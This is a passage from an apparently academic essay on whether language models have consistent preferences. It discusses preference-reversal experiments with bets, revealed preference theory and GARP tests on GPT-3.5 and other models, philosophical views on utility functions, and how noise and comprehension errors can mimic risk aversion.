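A preregistered experiment in 2026 repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of a safer bet and a long shot, some with nearly equal expected values and others with a modest advantage for one bet. Another eight pairs, in which one bet was plainly better, served as dominance checks. For each pair, the models chose a bet in one call and priced each bet in a separate call, with no memory between calls. The prompts came in three formats, which gave probabilities as decimals, gave them as fractions, or described the choice in terms of ownership. Each model answered every question ten times at its lowest reasoning setting and ten times at its highest, for a total of 25,920 calls.

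To measure inconsistency, let c be the share of choices that go to the safer bet, and v the probability that a model prices the safer bet higher, counting a tie as one half. If we pair choices and prices at random, they disagree with probability

I = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

The first term covers the human pattern and the second covers its opposite. If a model chooses the safer bet 80 per cent of the time but prices it higher only 35 per cent of the time, I is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59 per cent. However the answers are paired, they must disagree at least |c − v| of the time, here 45 per cent, because the model chooses the safer bet that much more often than it prices it higher.

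The table gives averages over the four models for prompts with decimal probabilities.

| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Inconsistency that no pairing can remove | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The total of 48.4 per cent is weak evidence, since random answers would score 50. The direction of the reversals is better evidence. Random answers would produce both kinds equally often, but the models showed the human pattern about four times as often as its opposite. Subtracting the third row from the second gives the average of c − v, which is how much more often the models chose the safer bet than priced it higher. The difference was 29 percentage points at the lowest setting and 20 at the highest.

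All four models became more consistent at the highest reasoning setting, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least. Total inconsistency fell by 17.7 points, but the part that remains however the answers are paired fell by only 7.1, so more reasoning did more to steady the models' answers than to make their prices agree with their choices.

Ties in price make these figures harder to interpret. A model that computes expected values will price a 90 per cent chance of 10 dollars and a 30 per cent chance of 30 dollars at 9 dollars each. If it always breaks the tie by choosing the safer bet, it has done nothing inconsistent. But c is then 1 and v is 0.5, so the formula gives an inconsistency of 50 per cent, all of it in the human direction. The models did often price the riskier bet higher, but the averages combine those cases with ties. The problem may be worse at the highest reasoning setting if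 models calculate expected value more often there.

### What the dominance checks rule out

The models were rarely inconsistent on pairs where one bet was plainly better than the other. A model that mixed up prizes and probabilities, or did not understand what a selling price was, should have contradicted itself on those pairs too. The reversals are therefore unlikely to come from a general failure to understand the bets.

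The checks are less informative about arithmetic, because a model can recognise a dominated bet without multiplying its probability by its prize. If two bets both pay 30 dollars, the one with the higher chance of winning is better. In the other pairs, one bet has the better chance and the other has the bigger prize, so mistakes in weighing chance against prize could appear only there.

Some comprehension errors would also pass the checks. If a model reads 0.3 as 0.4 when it prices a bet, it will price a 30 per cent chance of 30 dollars at 12 dollars instead of 9, but still above a 20 per cent chance of the same prize. This misreading would produce a reversal only if it were stronger when the model prices a bet than when it chooses one, because a model that misread the probability the same way both times would also choose the long shot.

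Language models might also reverse their preferences because their training data describes people who do. The bets closely resemble those in a well-known experiment, and a model could reproduce the usual answers without weighing the bets. Bets in unfamiliar forms would help to test this.

An experimenter could also test the compatibility hypothesis by asking the model for a probability instead of a price, such as what chance of winning 10 dollars would be as good as a 30 per cent chance of winning 30. An answer below 90 per cent would imply that the model prefers the safer bet in the earlier example, a 90 per cent chance of winning 10 dollars. If the model gives such answers but still prices the long shot higher, the scale of the answer is affecting the preference. If its answers agree with its prices, the compatibility hypothesis does not explain its reversals.

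### What would this person pay?

Models also give mismatched valuations when they estimate what someone else would pay. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of a user, such as a traveller who mainly wants a low fare. In some prompts, the model estimated the most the user would pay for one flight, apartment or hotel room. In others, it estimated how much the price of the second of two offers would have to change for the user to like both equally. Each model answered 300 such questions 15 times.

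The two kinds of answer should agree. Say two flights cost 280 and 300 dollars, and a model estimates that the user would pay up to 300 for the first and 350 for the second. The first flight is then worth 20 dollars more than its price and the second 50 dollars more, so the second fare could rise by 30 dollars before the offers were equally good. If the model answers 75 when asked directly how much that fare could rise, 45 dollars are unexplained, though both answers still favour the second flight. A direct answer of −10 would favour the first, which would be a reversal.

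Ford and colleagues looked for the set of dollar values that came closest to a model's average answers. The table shows the typical remaining error as a percentage of the listed prices. It also shows in how many of 48 pairs the two kinds of answer differed by a statistically detectable amount, and in how many they clearly favoured opposite offers.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Mismatches | Reversals |
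|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

Mismatches were common but reversals were not. The number of mismatches is a poor guide to a model's consistency. Qwen had by far the largest error on hotels but the fewest mismatches, probably because its answers varied so much that mismatches were harder to detect.

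The hotel figures, which look alarming, are not comparable with the others. For each description of a traveller, the flight test fitted 19 dollar values to 38 average answers, so adjusting the values could hide much of the disagreement. The hotel test fitted only three values to 23 answers. It also included extreme offers, such as a half-star room at 1,000 dollars a night. Ford and colleagues assume that an extra dollar matters equally at every price, which might not be true for a traveller on a fixed budget.

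Splitting one comparison into several also changed the result. When two apartments differ only in floor area, a model can estimate the value of the whole difference, or it can estimate the value of smaller steps that the experimenter adds up. Across four such comparisons of flights and apartments, the gap between the single estimate and the sum for GPT-OSS 120B averaged 8 per cent of the price with two steps and 36 per cent with sixteen. For Claude Opus 4.8, it rose from 6 to 17 per cent.

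All these answers are judgements about a described user, not expressions of the model's own preferences. A person could give inconsistent estimates of what a stranger would pay for a hotel and still know exactly where she herself wants to stay. The results still bear on the gambling experiment, because if models give mismatched numbers even when they estimate someone else's tastes, their reversals between bets may come from how they produce numbers in general and have little to do with preference.

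### When "no preference" is an option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) studied language models' cultural values in *Randomness, Not Representation* and concluded, like Slovic, that the question largely constructs the answer. They gave 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

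Models also judged 600 pairs of cover letters, with the letters in each pair written to differ on one of six contrasts in cultural style, such as individualist versus collectivist. Having models compare the letters side by side instead of scoring them separately significantly changed the ratings on three of the six contrasts. Asking for reasons before the rating also changed three. The difference between side-by-side and separate ratings is similar to the difference between choosing and pricing, but doesn't involve money or probability.

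Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the value of lives in 11 countries, two countries at a time. When the scale had four points and no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the scale had a fifth point for "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time.

As with the car and the 3,000 dollars, this could mean a true tie, a hidden ranking or no ranking at all. GPT-4o could have a ranking but use the neutral answer to avoid stating it, as a tactful person might call two colleagues equally good but always pick the same one for a project. Khan and colleagues believe instead that the scale largely creates the view it records. The forced answers were systematic, so they reveal a disposition, but it may be one that only a forced choice brings out.

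Testing unequal numbers of lives would help separate these interpretations. If GPT-4o values all lives equally, it should stop answering "no preference" when one option saves 11 people and the other saves 10, and always save the 11. If it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, it should save 10 Japanese people over 11 Americans even when a neutral answer is available. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings of countries and did not estimate exchange rates, so their result casts doubt on the rates but does not provide alternative estimates.

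Researchers who offer a neutral option must also decide how to treat neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* ranks a model's stated values by how often each one wins, counting only comparisons with a decisive answer. A model that answers "equal" 90 per cent of the time would still get a ranking, based only on the other 10 per cent.

### People reverse too

One reply is that people also reverse their preferences, and nobody concludes that they have none. Someone who chooses the safer bet but prices the long shot higher still prefers 16 dollars to 4, and winning to losing. Reversals make it doubtful that she has an exact rate of exchange between chances and prizes, but not that she has these simpler preferences. The models' good results on the dominance checks support the view that they have such preferences too.

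Some reversals may occur even when preferences are stable. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether random errors could explain the reversals they observed. They assumed that a person truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and that the chances of an error in choosing and of an error in pricing don't depend on which bet the person prefers. The proportions of the four possible combinations of choice and price then determine p(1 − p). For the first experiment, the result is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits the data.

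O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that this kind of test can fail because people differ. Their basic requirement is that someone with stable preferences favours the same bet more than half the time in both tasks, choosing and pricing. Suppose half of a group prefer the safer bet, and they choose it 95 per cent of the time and price it higher 55 per cent of the time. The other half prefer the long shot, and they choose the safer bet 45 per cent of the time and price it higher 5 per cent of the time. Everyone meets the requirement, yet the group as a whole chooses the safer bet 70 per cent of the time and prices it higher only 30 per cent of the time.

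O'Donoghue and colleagues applied their test to 323 earlier experiments. Even under their strictest assumptions about noise, only 20 per cent of the experiments differed detectably from what stable preferences allow. They then used a more powerful test on newer data, which included choices and valuations from the same people. This test rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groupings. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half of the groupings and less cautious in the rest. The more powerful test also assumes that preferences and noise follow bell curves, so a rejection could instead mean that this assumption is wrong.

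Language models are easier to test on this point, because an experimenter can put the same question to one model hundreds of times. The inconsistency formula can be rewritten as

I = ½ − 2(c − ½)(v − ½).

If the value of I for a pair of bets exceeds 50 per cent, c and v are on opposite sides of one half. The model usually chooses one bet and usually prices the other higher. Noise of the kind that O'Donoghue and colleagues describe cannot produce this pattern. The earlier example, with an I of 59 per cent, would be such a case if I stayed above 50 per cent over many answers. The four-model averages of 48.4 and 30.7 per cent cannot show how many pairs exceed 50 per cent, since an average can combine clear reversals with consistent answers.

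The comparison with people therefore removes one argument against attributing preferences to models, but it is not an argument for doing so. Ford and colleagues point out that the useful question is whether models are less consistent than people, and they propose giving both the same items. We also have other grounds for attributing preferences to people, who seek things out unprompted and can often say which of two conflicting answers they stand by.

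Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had chosen one bet but put a higher price on the other. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the experimenter explained how someone could exploit the inconsistency to drain their points, and two insisted that both answers reflected how they felt. An experimenter could interview a model the same way, but a model that changes its answer may only be agreeing with the experimenter. To guard against this, the experimenter could challenge the choice in some interviews and the price in others. If the model settles on the same bet every time, it has a preference that survives correction. If it gives up whichever answer the experimenter challenges, the interview has created the result, as the original questions may have done.

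## The view that a utility function only summarises behaviour

Even if a model works out its preferences afresh each time someone asks, its answers may follow a regular pattern that a utility function might describe well. According to *revealed preference theory*, preferences are nothing more than such a pattern, and a utility function is a compact summary of many choices. Someone who holds this view can accept claims 2 and 3 and ignore claim 4, that an inner state causes the choices.

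Revealed preference theory began in 1938, when Samuelson tried to replace utility, which economists could not measure, with conditions on what people buy (Beck 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker found conditions that had the same implications for demand as utility theory. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

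### Two orders of tea and coffee

An office manager has 10 dollars a day to spend on tea and coffee. On Monday, a tea costs 1 dollar and a coffee costs 2 dollars, and she buys 2 teas and 4 coffees. On Tuesday, the prices swap, and she buys 4 teas and 2 coffees.

Tuesday's order would have cost 8 dollars at Monday's prices, so on Monday she could have bought it and had 2 dollars left for more drinks. If she prefers more drinks to fewer, her choice shows that she strictly prefers Monday's order to Tuesday's. But Monday's order would also have cost 8 dollars at Tuesday's prices, so by the same reasoning she strictly prefers Tuesday's order to Monday's, and no utility function can rank each order above the other.

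The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including those that involve longer chains of purchases. An agent directly reveals a preference for bundle x over bundle y by buying x when y costs no more. It indirectly reveals a preference for x over y if a chain of directly revealed preferences leads from x to y. If an agent has revealed a preference for x over y in either way, GARP requires that it never buy y when x is strictly cheaper.

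Afriat's theorem connects the axiom to utility. As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets it out, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that rises with the quantity of each good would make every purchase the best the agent could afford. There is also an arithmetical version. For each purchase t, we need a utility u_t and a positive number λ_t, roughly the value of an extra dollar, such that for every pair of purchases

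u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t · p_t · (x_s − x_t),

where x_t is the bundle and p_t the prices. The part after λ_t is how much more bundle s would have cost than bundle t at the prices of occasion t.

For the office manager, that difference is −2 dollars in both directions, so Tuesday's utility would have to be both lower and higher than Monday's, which is impossible. Buying 1 tea and 8 coffees on Tuesday instead would have avoided the contradiction, because that order would have cost 17 dollars on Monday. With Monday's utility at 0 and both λs at 1, Tuesday's could then be anything from 2 to 7. Purchases that satisfy GARP usually fit many utility functions, and the theorem does not single out one as the agent's own.

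### Near misses and lucky passes

A single slip is enough to violate GARP, so economists also measure how serious the violations are. To calculate the *critical cost efficiency index*, they shrink every budget by the same factor when working out what else the agent could have bought. The index is the largest factor at which the contradictions disappear, so a perfectly consistent agent scores 1. The manager scores 0.8 because the order she turned down each day cost 8 of her 10 dollars.

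Another measure, the money pump index, measures what a trader could in principle gain from the inconsistency. The trader could buy Tuesday's drinks for 8 dollars at Monday's prices and sell them to her for 10 on Tuesday. They could also buy Monday's drinks at Tuesday's prices and sell them to her on Monday, for a total profit of 4 dollars on sales of 20. Andrews points out that this index is positive exactly when GARP fails, whereas the efficiency index can equal 1 despite a violation if two bundles cost the same.

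A high score means little if random choices would also earn one. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces this concern to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers choosing at random among the bundles that use up their budget. If the manager split her money at random, she would contradict herself only if she spent more than two-thirds of it on the more expensive drink on both days. The chance of that is one-third on each day, or one-ninth overall, so eight in nine random choosers would pass a test with these two budgets. A test needs many budgets that cross one another to detect most random choosers.

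Averaging makes the problem worse, because random splits average out over many days to half the money on each drink. Someone who spent half on each drink every day would never violate GARP, and would maximise a utility function equal to the number of teas times the number of coffees. Researchers who test only a model's average choices could therefore mistake random choices for ones that maximise a utility function.

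### GPT-3.5 divides 100 points

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the test to GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at different prices each time. Depending on the version, the goods were two risky assets, a payment today and one in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran each version 100 times.

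Between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each version contained no violation of GARP, and the average efficiency index was between 0.997 and 0.999. For a sample of 347 Americans, the average index was between 0.963 and 0.985 across the four versions. The test had enough power to detect random choice, since 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

Chen and colleagues then fitted a utility function to the choices in each version. Apart from steps that leave the ranking of bundles unchanged, it was

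U = α·x₁^ρ + (1 − α)·x₂^ρ,

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two goods, α is the weight on the first good and ρ sets how quickly extra units lose value. The table gives the estimates from the pooled choices.

| Goods, with the one that α weights | α, GPT-3.5 | α, people | ρ, GPT-3.5 | ρ, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets (the better outcome) | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Payments over time (today's) | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
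| Money for two people (its own) | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
| Food (meat) | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 is more patient than people, cares more about others and is less fond of meat. But its numbers barely change across the four sets of choices, while the human numbers change much more. Roughly the same function, √x₁ + √x₂, describes all four sets of GPT-3.5's choices. If one good costs twice as much as the other, the function puts a third of the points on the more expensive one, whether that is meat or a stranger's income. This looks more like a general rule for dividing points than like four separate attitudes. An experimenter could test this by replacing the tomatoes with spoiled ones. If the model kept buying them, it would be following the rule, and the fitted function would not be evidence of its taste in food.

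The rule, if there was one, did not hold when the format changed. The original prompts gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, the average index fell to between 0.698 and 0.901, depending on the goods. When they had the model pick from 11 listed bundles, it fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. People also became less consistent, but not by as much. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 fell back on familiar phrases such as "50-50 split" when prices were stated in an unfamiliar way. That habit alone can't explain the lower scores, because a model that always split its points evenly would satisfy GARP perfectly.

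Someone who treats utility as a summary can accept all this and say that the function summarises choices in one format but not in another. But it is hard to decide which choices belong in the same summary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the classical theory presumes a single agent with explicit budgets, and that results for language models depend on the prompt, the version and the subject. Andrews describes a 2025 experiment in which models became much less consistent after prompts assigned them roles such as economist or biotechnology expert. He reasonably proposes fixing a role and testing for consistency within it, but the result then describes the model only in that role.

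### Thirty-nine models answer moral questions

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) extended the method to moral opinions. In October 2024 he gave 39 models five statements to rate from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that withholding the truth is acceptable if it prevents emotional harm, and another was that some risk to a few people is acceptable if it saves many lives.

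Opinions have no market prices, so Seror imposed trade-offs between ratings instead. In one round, twice the first rating plus the other four had to equal 12, so each extra point of agreement with the first statement meant two fewer points across the other four. Since a model's ideal answer may lie in the middle of the scale, other rounds measured some ratings downwards from 5, which reversed the trade-off. Each model faced 160 such rounds and picked one of 100 listed combinations of ratings in each.

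No model satisfied GARP. Seror therefore compared each model's efficiency index with those of 1,000 datasets of random picks from the same lists. Seven models scored higher than at least 95 per cent of the random datasets, and he counts these as approximately rational. Their scores ranged from 0.333 to 0.417. A score of 0.4 means the contradictions disappear only after every budget shrinks by 60 per cent. Seror warns against taking these figures at face value, because the 100 listed combinations may have left out the one a consistent model would have picked.

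If all 39 models had answered at random, about two would have passed. Seven did, which suggests that some of them had a real pattern but doesn't show which ones. Capability didn't predict success. Llama 3.2 1B passed, while GPT-4o and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did not. By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models fitted a utility function better, though the tasks were very different.

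Seror also fitted a utility function to each of the seven, with an ideal rating for every statement. All the ideals lay between 2.2 and 3.06, which he reads as a neutral moral stance. But his rounds measured ratings from every corner of the scale, so random picks would also average close to 2.5, and a function fitted to them would tend to have its ideal near the middle. Llama 3.2 1B rated all five statements 0 when it could answer freely, yet its fitted ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests it may have censored its free answers, but it may also have had no stable opinion for either method to find. He treats the fitted functions as secondary evidence, since no utility function can exactly fit answers that violate GARP.

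Passing the test does not show moral understanding, as Seror says himself. A model could give consistent answers by imitating the moral writing in its training data. He did not test whether the answers would stay the same if the questions were reworded, or whether the models would act on them. Mistral Medium added a note to one answer saying it had picked at random because it had no personal preferences.

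### Patterns and black boxes

If a model's choices follow a utility function, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view implies that the function could describe a real pattern and not just be a convenient fiction. Studying a chess computer's circuits helps very little in predicting its next move. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then work out what a good player would do. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*, and held that to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour the stance reliably predicts.

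In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett added a test. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, even if the description gets some items wrong. By this test, which resembles Katzir's criterion for grammars, an ordering that fits a model's choices with only a few exceptions counts as a real pattern. Dennett accepted that two observers can find different patterns in the same data, one simpler but with more exceptions, and that there may be no further fact about which is right. One researcher might fit a single ordering and call the rest noise, while another fits three orderings with less noise. If the two predict equally well, then on Dennett's view there may be nothing, in the model's choices or elsewhere, that settles which description is true.

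Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the economists' practice of treating preferences as redescriptions of actual or hypothetical choices, mainly because it lets them leave open what causes those choices. People choose from habit, impulse, a sense of duty or long deliberation, and economists have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. The same mathematics works for all of them as long as they choose consistently. The argument extends easily to language models, because researchers can often record thousands of a model's choices without knowing what produced them.

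Thoma also argues that the preferences in decision theory are too detailed to be ordinary mental states. Someone may drink coffee most mornings but tea before an important meeting. To represent her choices with one consistent ordering, we have to rank coffee on a quiet day separately from coffee before a meeting, and so on for every circumstance that could matter. But on a quiet day she likes the taste of coffee and has no such ranking in mind.

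Beck objects that a theory of mental states can also treat the mechanism as a black box. *Functionalism* identifies a mental state by what it does, such as responding to information and producing choices, rather than by what it is made of. A functionalist can therefore attribute preferences to people, pigeons and perhaps machines without describing their mechanisms. The two views differ on the lookup table that holds an expected-utility maximiser's answers. On Thoma's interpretation, the table has preferences because it gives those answers, whereas a functionalist would first ask whether any state in the table plays the right causal role.

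Critics also complain that a summary cannot explain anything. If preferring tea just means choosing tea, then "it chose tea because it prefers tea" is empty. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work by unifying many facts, without naming their causes. The two numbers that describe 2,500 of GPT-3.5's food choices do unify them. But they did not indicate that the model's consistency would collapse when the prices appeared in a different form, and knowing what caused the choices might have.

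### What she thought she was buying

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has made a more damaging objection since at least 2000, when he argued in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that economists should abandon the concept of revealed preference. In a later book chapter, *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011), he argues that preferences determine choices only together with beliefs. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. Someone who inferred from this that Sam prefers wasabi would make bad predictions about what he will eat next.

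The office manager's contradiction may have the same source. If she mixed up the two prices each day, she thought that the 2 dollars she spent on tea and the 8 she spent on coffee on Monday would buy 1 tea and 8 coffees. On Tuesday she expected 8 teas and 1 coffee. At the prices she believed in, each order would have been too expensive on the other day, so her choices were consistent. Whether the same purchases violate GARP therefore depends on what she believed.

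Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts part of this objection. She allows the chooser's beliefs into the description of the options but still treats the preference itself as a pattern of choice. On this view, Sam chose what he took to be avocado, and the manager chose what she took to be 8 coffees and a tea.

This concession matters when a model reads a 0.5 chance of 20 tokens as a 0.4 chance and therefore switches from the gamble to the sure amount at 8 tokens. Its choices are risk averse if we describe the gamble as printed, but risk neutral if we describe it as the model read it. Thoma's version of the theory can therefore separate a misreading from a preference without attributing any inner valuation to the model. It is less clear how to treat arithmetic errors. A model that reads the gamble correctly but multiplies 0.5 by 20 and gets 8 has no false belief about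 the prize or the probability. We could describe the option as an even chance of 20 tokens or as a gamble that the model takes to be worth 8 on average. These descriptions lead to different preferences, and the theory gives no obvious way to choose between them.

Another problem is that we often infer beliefs from choices by assuming preferences. We suspect the manager misread the prices because we doubt she would want fewer drinks for her money. Without separate evidence about an agent's beliefs, its choices can fit many combinations of beliefs and preferences.

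### Any behaviour fits some utility function

If researchers may redescribe options, they can remove every inconsistency. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Researchers can split A into "A when B was available" and "A when C was available", and split B and C in the same way. Each of the six new options appears in only one choice, so the cycle is gone. A utility function that assigns 1 to the three chosen options and 0 to the three rejected ones then fits every choice.

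Any set of choices fits some utility function if we describe the options in enough detail. If a model gives different answers to the same question at different times, we can add the time of day to the description, and the answers no longer conflict. Similarly, an office manager who chooses tea on Monday but not on Tuesday is consistent if tea on Monday is a different good from tea on Tuesday. But if every possible set of choices fits some utility function, we learn nothing about a model by saying that it has one.

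The philosopher John Broome gave one answer in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He allows an option to be split in two only if the difference could make it rational to prefer one version to the other. In his example, Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering over home. These preferences look cyclic, but Maurice explains that it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go to the mountains. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, then staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, and Maurice is consistent. If the only difference were that someone had mentioned the mountains first, Broome's rule would forbid the split.

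The rule explains why a model is allowed to change its moral judgement when a betrayal becomes more serious, but not when the answer letters change. However, it requires a view about what is worth caring about, which consistency alone cannot supply. Broome welcomed this result because he was arguing against moderate Humeans, who hold that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. Hadrien Mamou reports Broome's conclusion that, without some further requirement of rationality, transitivity would rule out nothing.

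In *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, Mamou defends the moderate Humean by arguing that standard decision theory starts from a description of the options that already captures everything relevant to the agent. Transitivity then rules out some patterns of preference, because we cannot redescribe the options afterwards to remove a violation. This works well enough for Maurice, who can tell us that he cares about cowardice. With a language model, finding out what is relevant to it is usually part of the task.

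A researcher can choose a description by how well it predicts a model's choices, without first deciding what the model ought to care about. Beck quotes a standard account of how economists use revealed preference: they fit a utility function to choices from some sets of options and use it to infer choices from others. The redescribed function for the cycle cannot do this. If each of ten options counts as a different option for each rival it is paired with, there are 90 options and 45 unrelated comparisons. The function takes as much information to write down as the list of choices, and it gives no prediction for a pair the model has not faced. A single ordering of the original ten options could predict the choice from that pair, and the prediction could turn out to be wrong.

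A utility function should also have to predict choices better than simpler rules do, not just better than chance. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's choices were hardly more accurate than a crude sorting into five groups could be. For GPT-3.5's food choices, the simpler rule is to divide points by price and ignore what the goods are. Predicting a model's answers to more questions of the same kind is also a weaker achievement than predicting what it does when carrying out a task.

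By this standard, "A when B was available" is sometimes a legitimate option. Gemma 4's odds of choosing one portfolio over another shifted sharply when Buchanan and Foster added a third that was worse than both. A researcher could include the third portfolio in the description of the other two, fit the size of the shift on some menus, and try to predict it on menus where a different inferior portfolio was added. If the predictions succeeded, the extra detail would describe a real regularity in Gemma 4's choices, although Broome could still deny that the third portfolio gave the model any reason to choose differently.

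## What happens to risk choices when comprehension, arithmetic and format errors are removed

A utility function that fits a model's choices also fits the errors in them. On many common tests of attitudes to risk, errors fall more often in one direction than another, so more data doesn't cancel them out, and even random answers can look like caution.

### How random answers come to look like caution

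Andersson, Holm and colleagues, in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability* (2013), showed this by giving a large sample of Danish adults a list of ten choices. In every row, the safer option was an even chance of 30 or 50 crowns, averaging 40. The riskier option was an even chance of 5 crowns or a larger prize, which rose from 60 crowns in the first row to 220 in the last. A risk-neutral person takes the safer option in the first two rows and the riskier option in the other eight. In those first two rows, the riskier option averages only 32.50 and 37.50 crowns.

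Now suppose that in each row, with probability e, a risk-neutral person loses concentration and picks at random. She then takes the safer option with probability 1 − e/2 in the first two rows and e/2 in the other eight, so her expected number of safe choices is

2(1 − e/2) + 8(e/2) = 2 + 3e.

If e is 0.4, she averages 3.2 safe choices, and a researcher who counts safe choices will think she is risk averse. Someone who answers entirely at random averages 5. This bias arises because a slip can add a safe choice in eight rows but remove one in only two.

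A different list can reverse the bias. In a second list, a risk-neutral person makes five safe choices, so her errors cancel out on average. But a risk-averse person who would make seven safe choices without errors makes 7 − 2e on average with them, so she appears less risk-averse than she is.

People with higher scores on a test of abstract reasoning made fewer safe choices on the first list and more on the second. Among the 905 people who completed both lists and switched at least once in each, the correlations were −0.12 and 0.08. These are small, but a real link between reasoning ability and attitude to risk should have the same sign on both lists. When Andersson and colleagues let the amount of noise vary with ability, they found that ability predicted noise but not risk aversion. A comparison of weak and strong language models could also confuse a difference in error rates with a difference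 in risk preferences, since weaker models presumably make more errors.

### Gambles without the risk

Some errors are systematic, and no amount of averaging would remove them. People typically value a 10 per cent chance of 25 dollars at more than its expected value of 2.50 dollars, and a 90 per cent chance at less than 22.50. The usual explanation is that they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether this pattern depends on risk at all.

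He described each gamble as 100 boxes, for example 90 with 25 dollars and 10 with nothing. In the lottery version, participants received the contents of one box opened at random. In the other version, which he calls a *deterministic mirror*, they received the average of all 100 boxes, here 22.50 dollars for certain. Both versions use the same numbers, but the mirror involves no risk, so a participant's attitude to risk cannot explain valuing it at less than 22.50 dollars.

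People misvalued the mirrors in the same pattern as the lotteries, and on average the pattern was 97 per cent as strong. People who strayed further from expected value in one also tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.68. Only 14 per cent of people showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors. The pattern also persisted when Oprea made the arithmetic easier by using 4 boxes instead of 100. He concludes that much of what economists have taken for attitudes to risk consists of mistakes people make because gambles are hard to value.

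*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses Oprea's data and attributes his results to a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued the riskless mirrors at their expected value but still overvalued unlikely gains and undervalued likely ones in lotteries.

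Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21 per cent of the participants put a higher value on a plainly worse prospect, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier experiments. He also explains that confusion can produce the usual pattern, because someone who doesn't know what to answer tends to pick a price near the middle of the scale, which is too high for a 10 per cent chance of 25 dollars and too low for a 90 per cent chance. Andersson and colleagues described the same drift toward the middle.

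In a reply, Oprea points out that his findings still hold among the participants without errors if one uses the mean instead of the median. Both results can be right if most careful participants price mirrors correctly and a minority err in the usual direction, because the median will then show no error but the mean will. The comprehension questions were also an imperfect filter, since 12 per cent of those who answered them all correctly still valued a worse prospect above a better one. The reanalysis suggests that many people still have an attitude to risk when they understand the task, but that average valuations can greatly exaggerate it.

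An experimenter could give a language model the same test by telling it that 50 boxes hold 20 tokens each, another 50 are empty, and it will receive the average of all 100. A model might switch from an even chance of 20 tokens to a sure amount when the sure amount reaches 8. The table shows what the test would reveal about such a model under four possible explanations of why it switches at 8. The sure amount always comes first.

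| Reading | Switch point, gamble | Switch point, mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Risk averse, utility x^0.76 | 8 | 10 |
| Risk neutral, reads one half as 0.4 | 8 | 8 |
| Risk neutral, drawn to the first option | 8 | 8 |
| Risk-weighted, r(0.5) = 0.4 | 8 | 10 |

The mirror distinguishes the model that misreads one half from the one that gives luck less weight, which no choice between two-prize gambles could do. It does not distinguish between the two attitudes to risk in the first and last rows.

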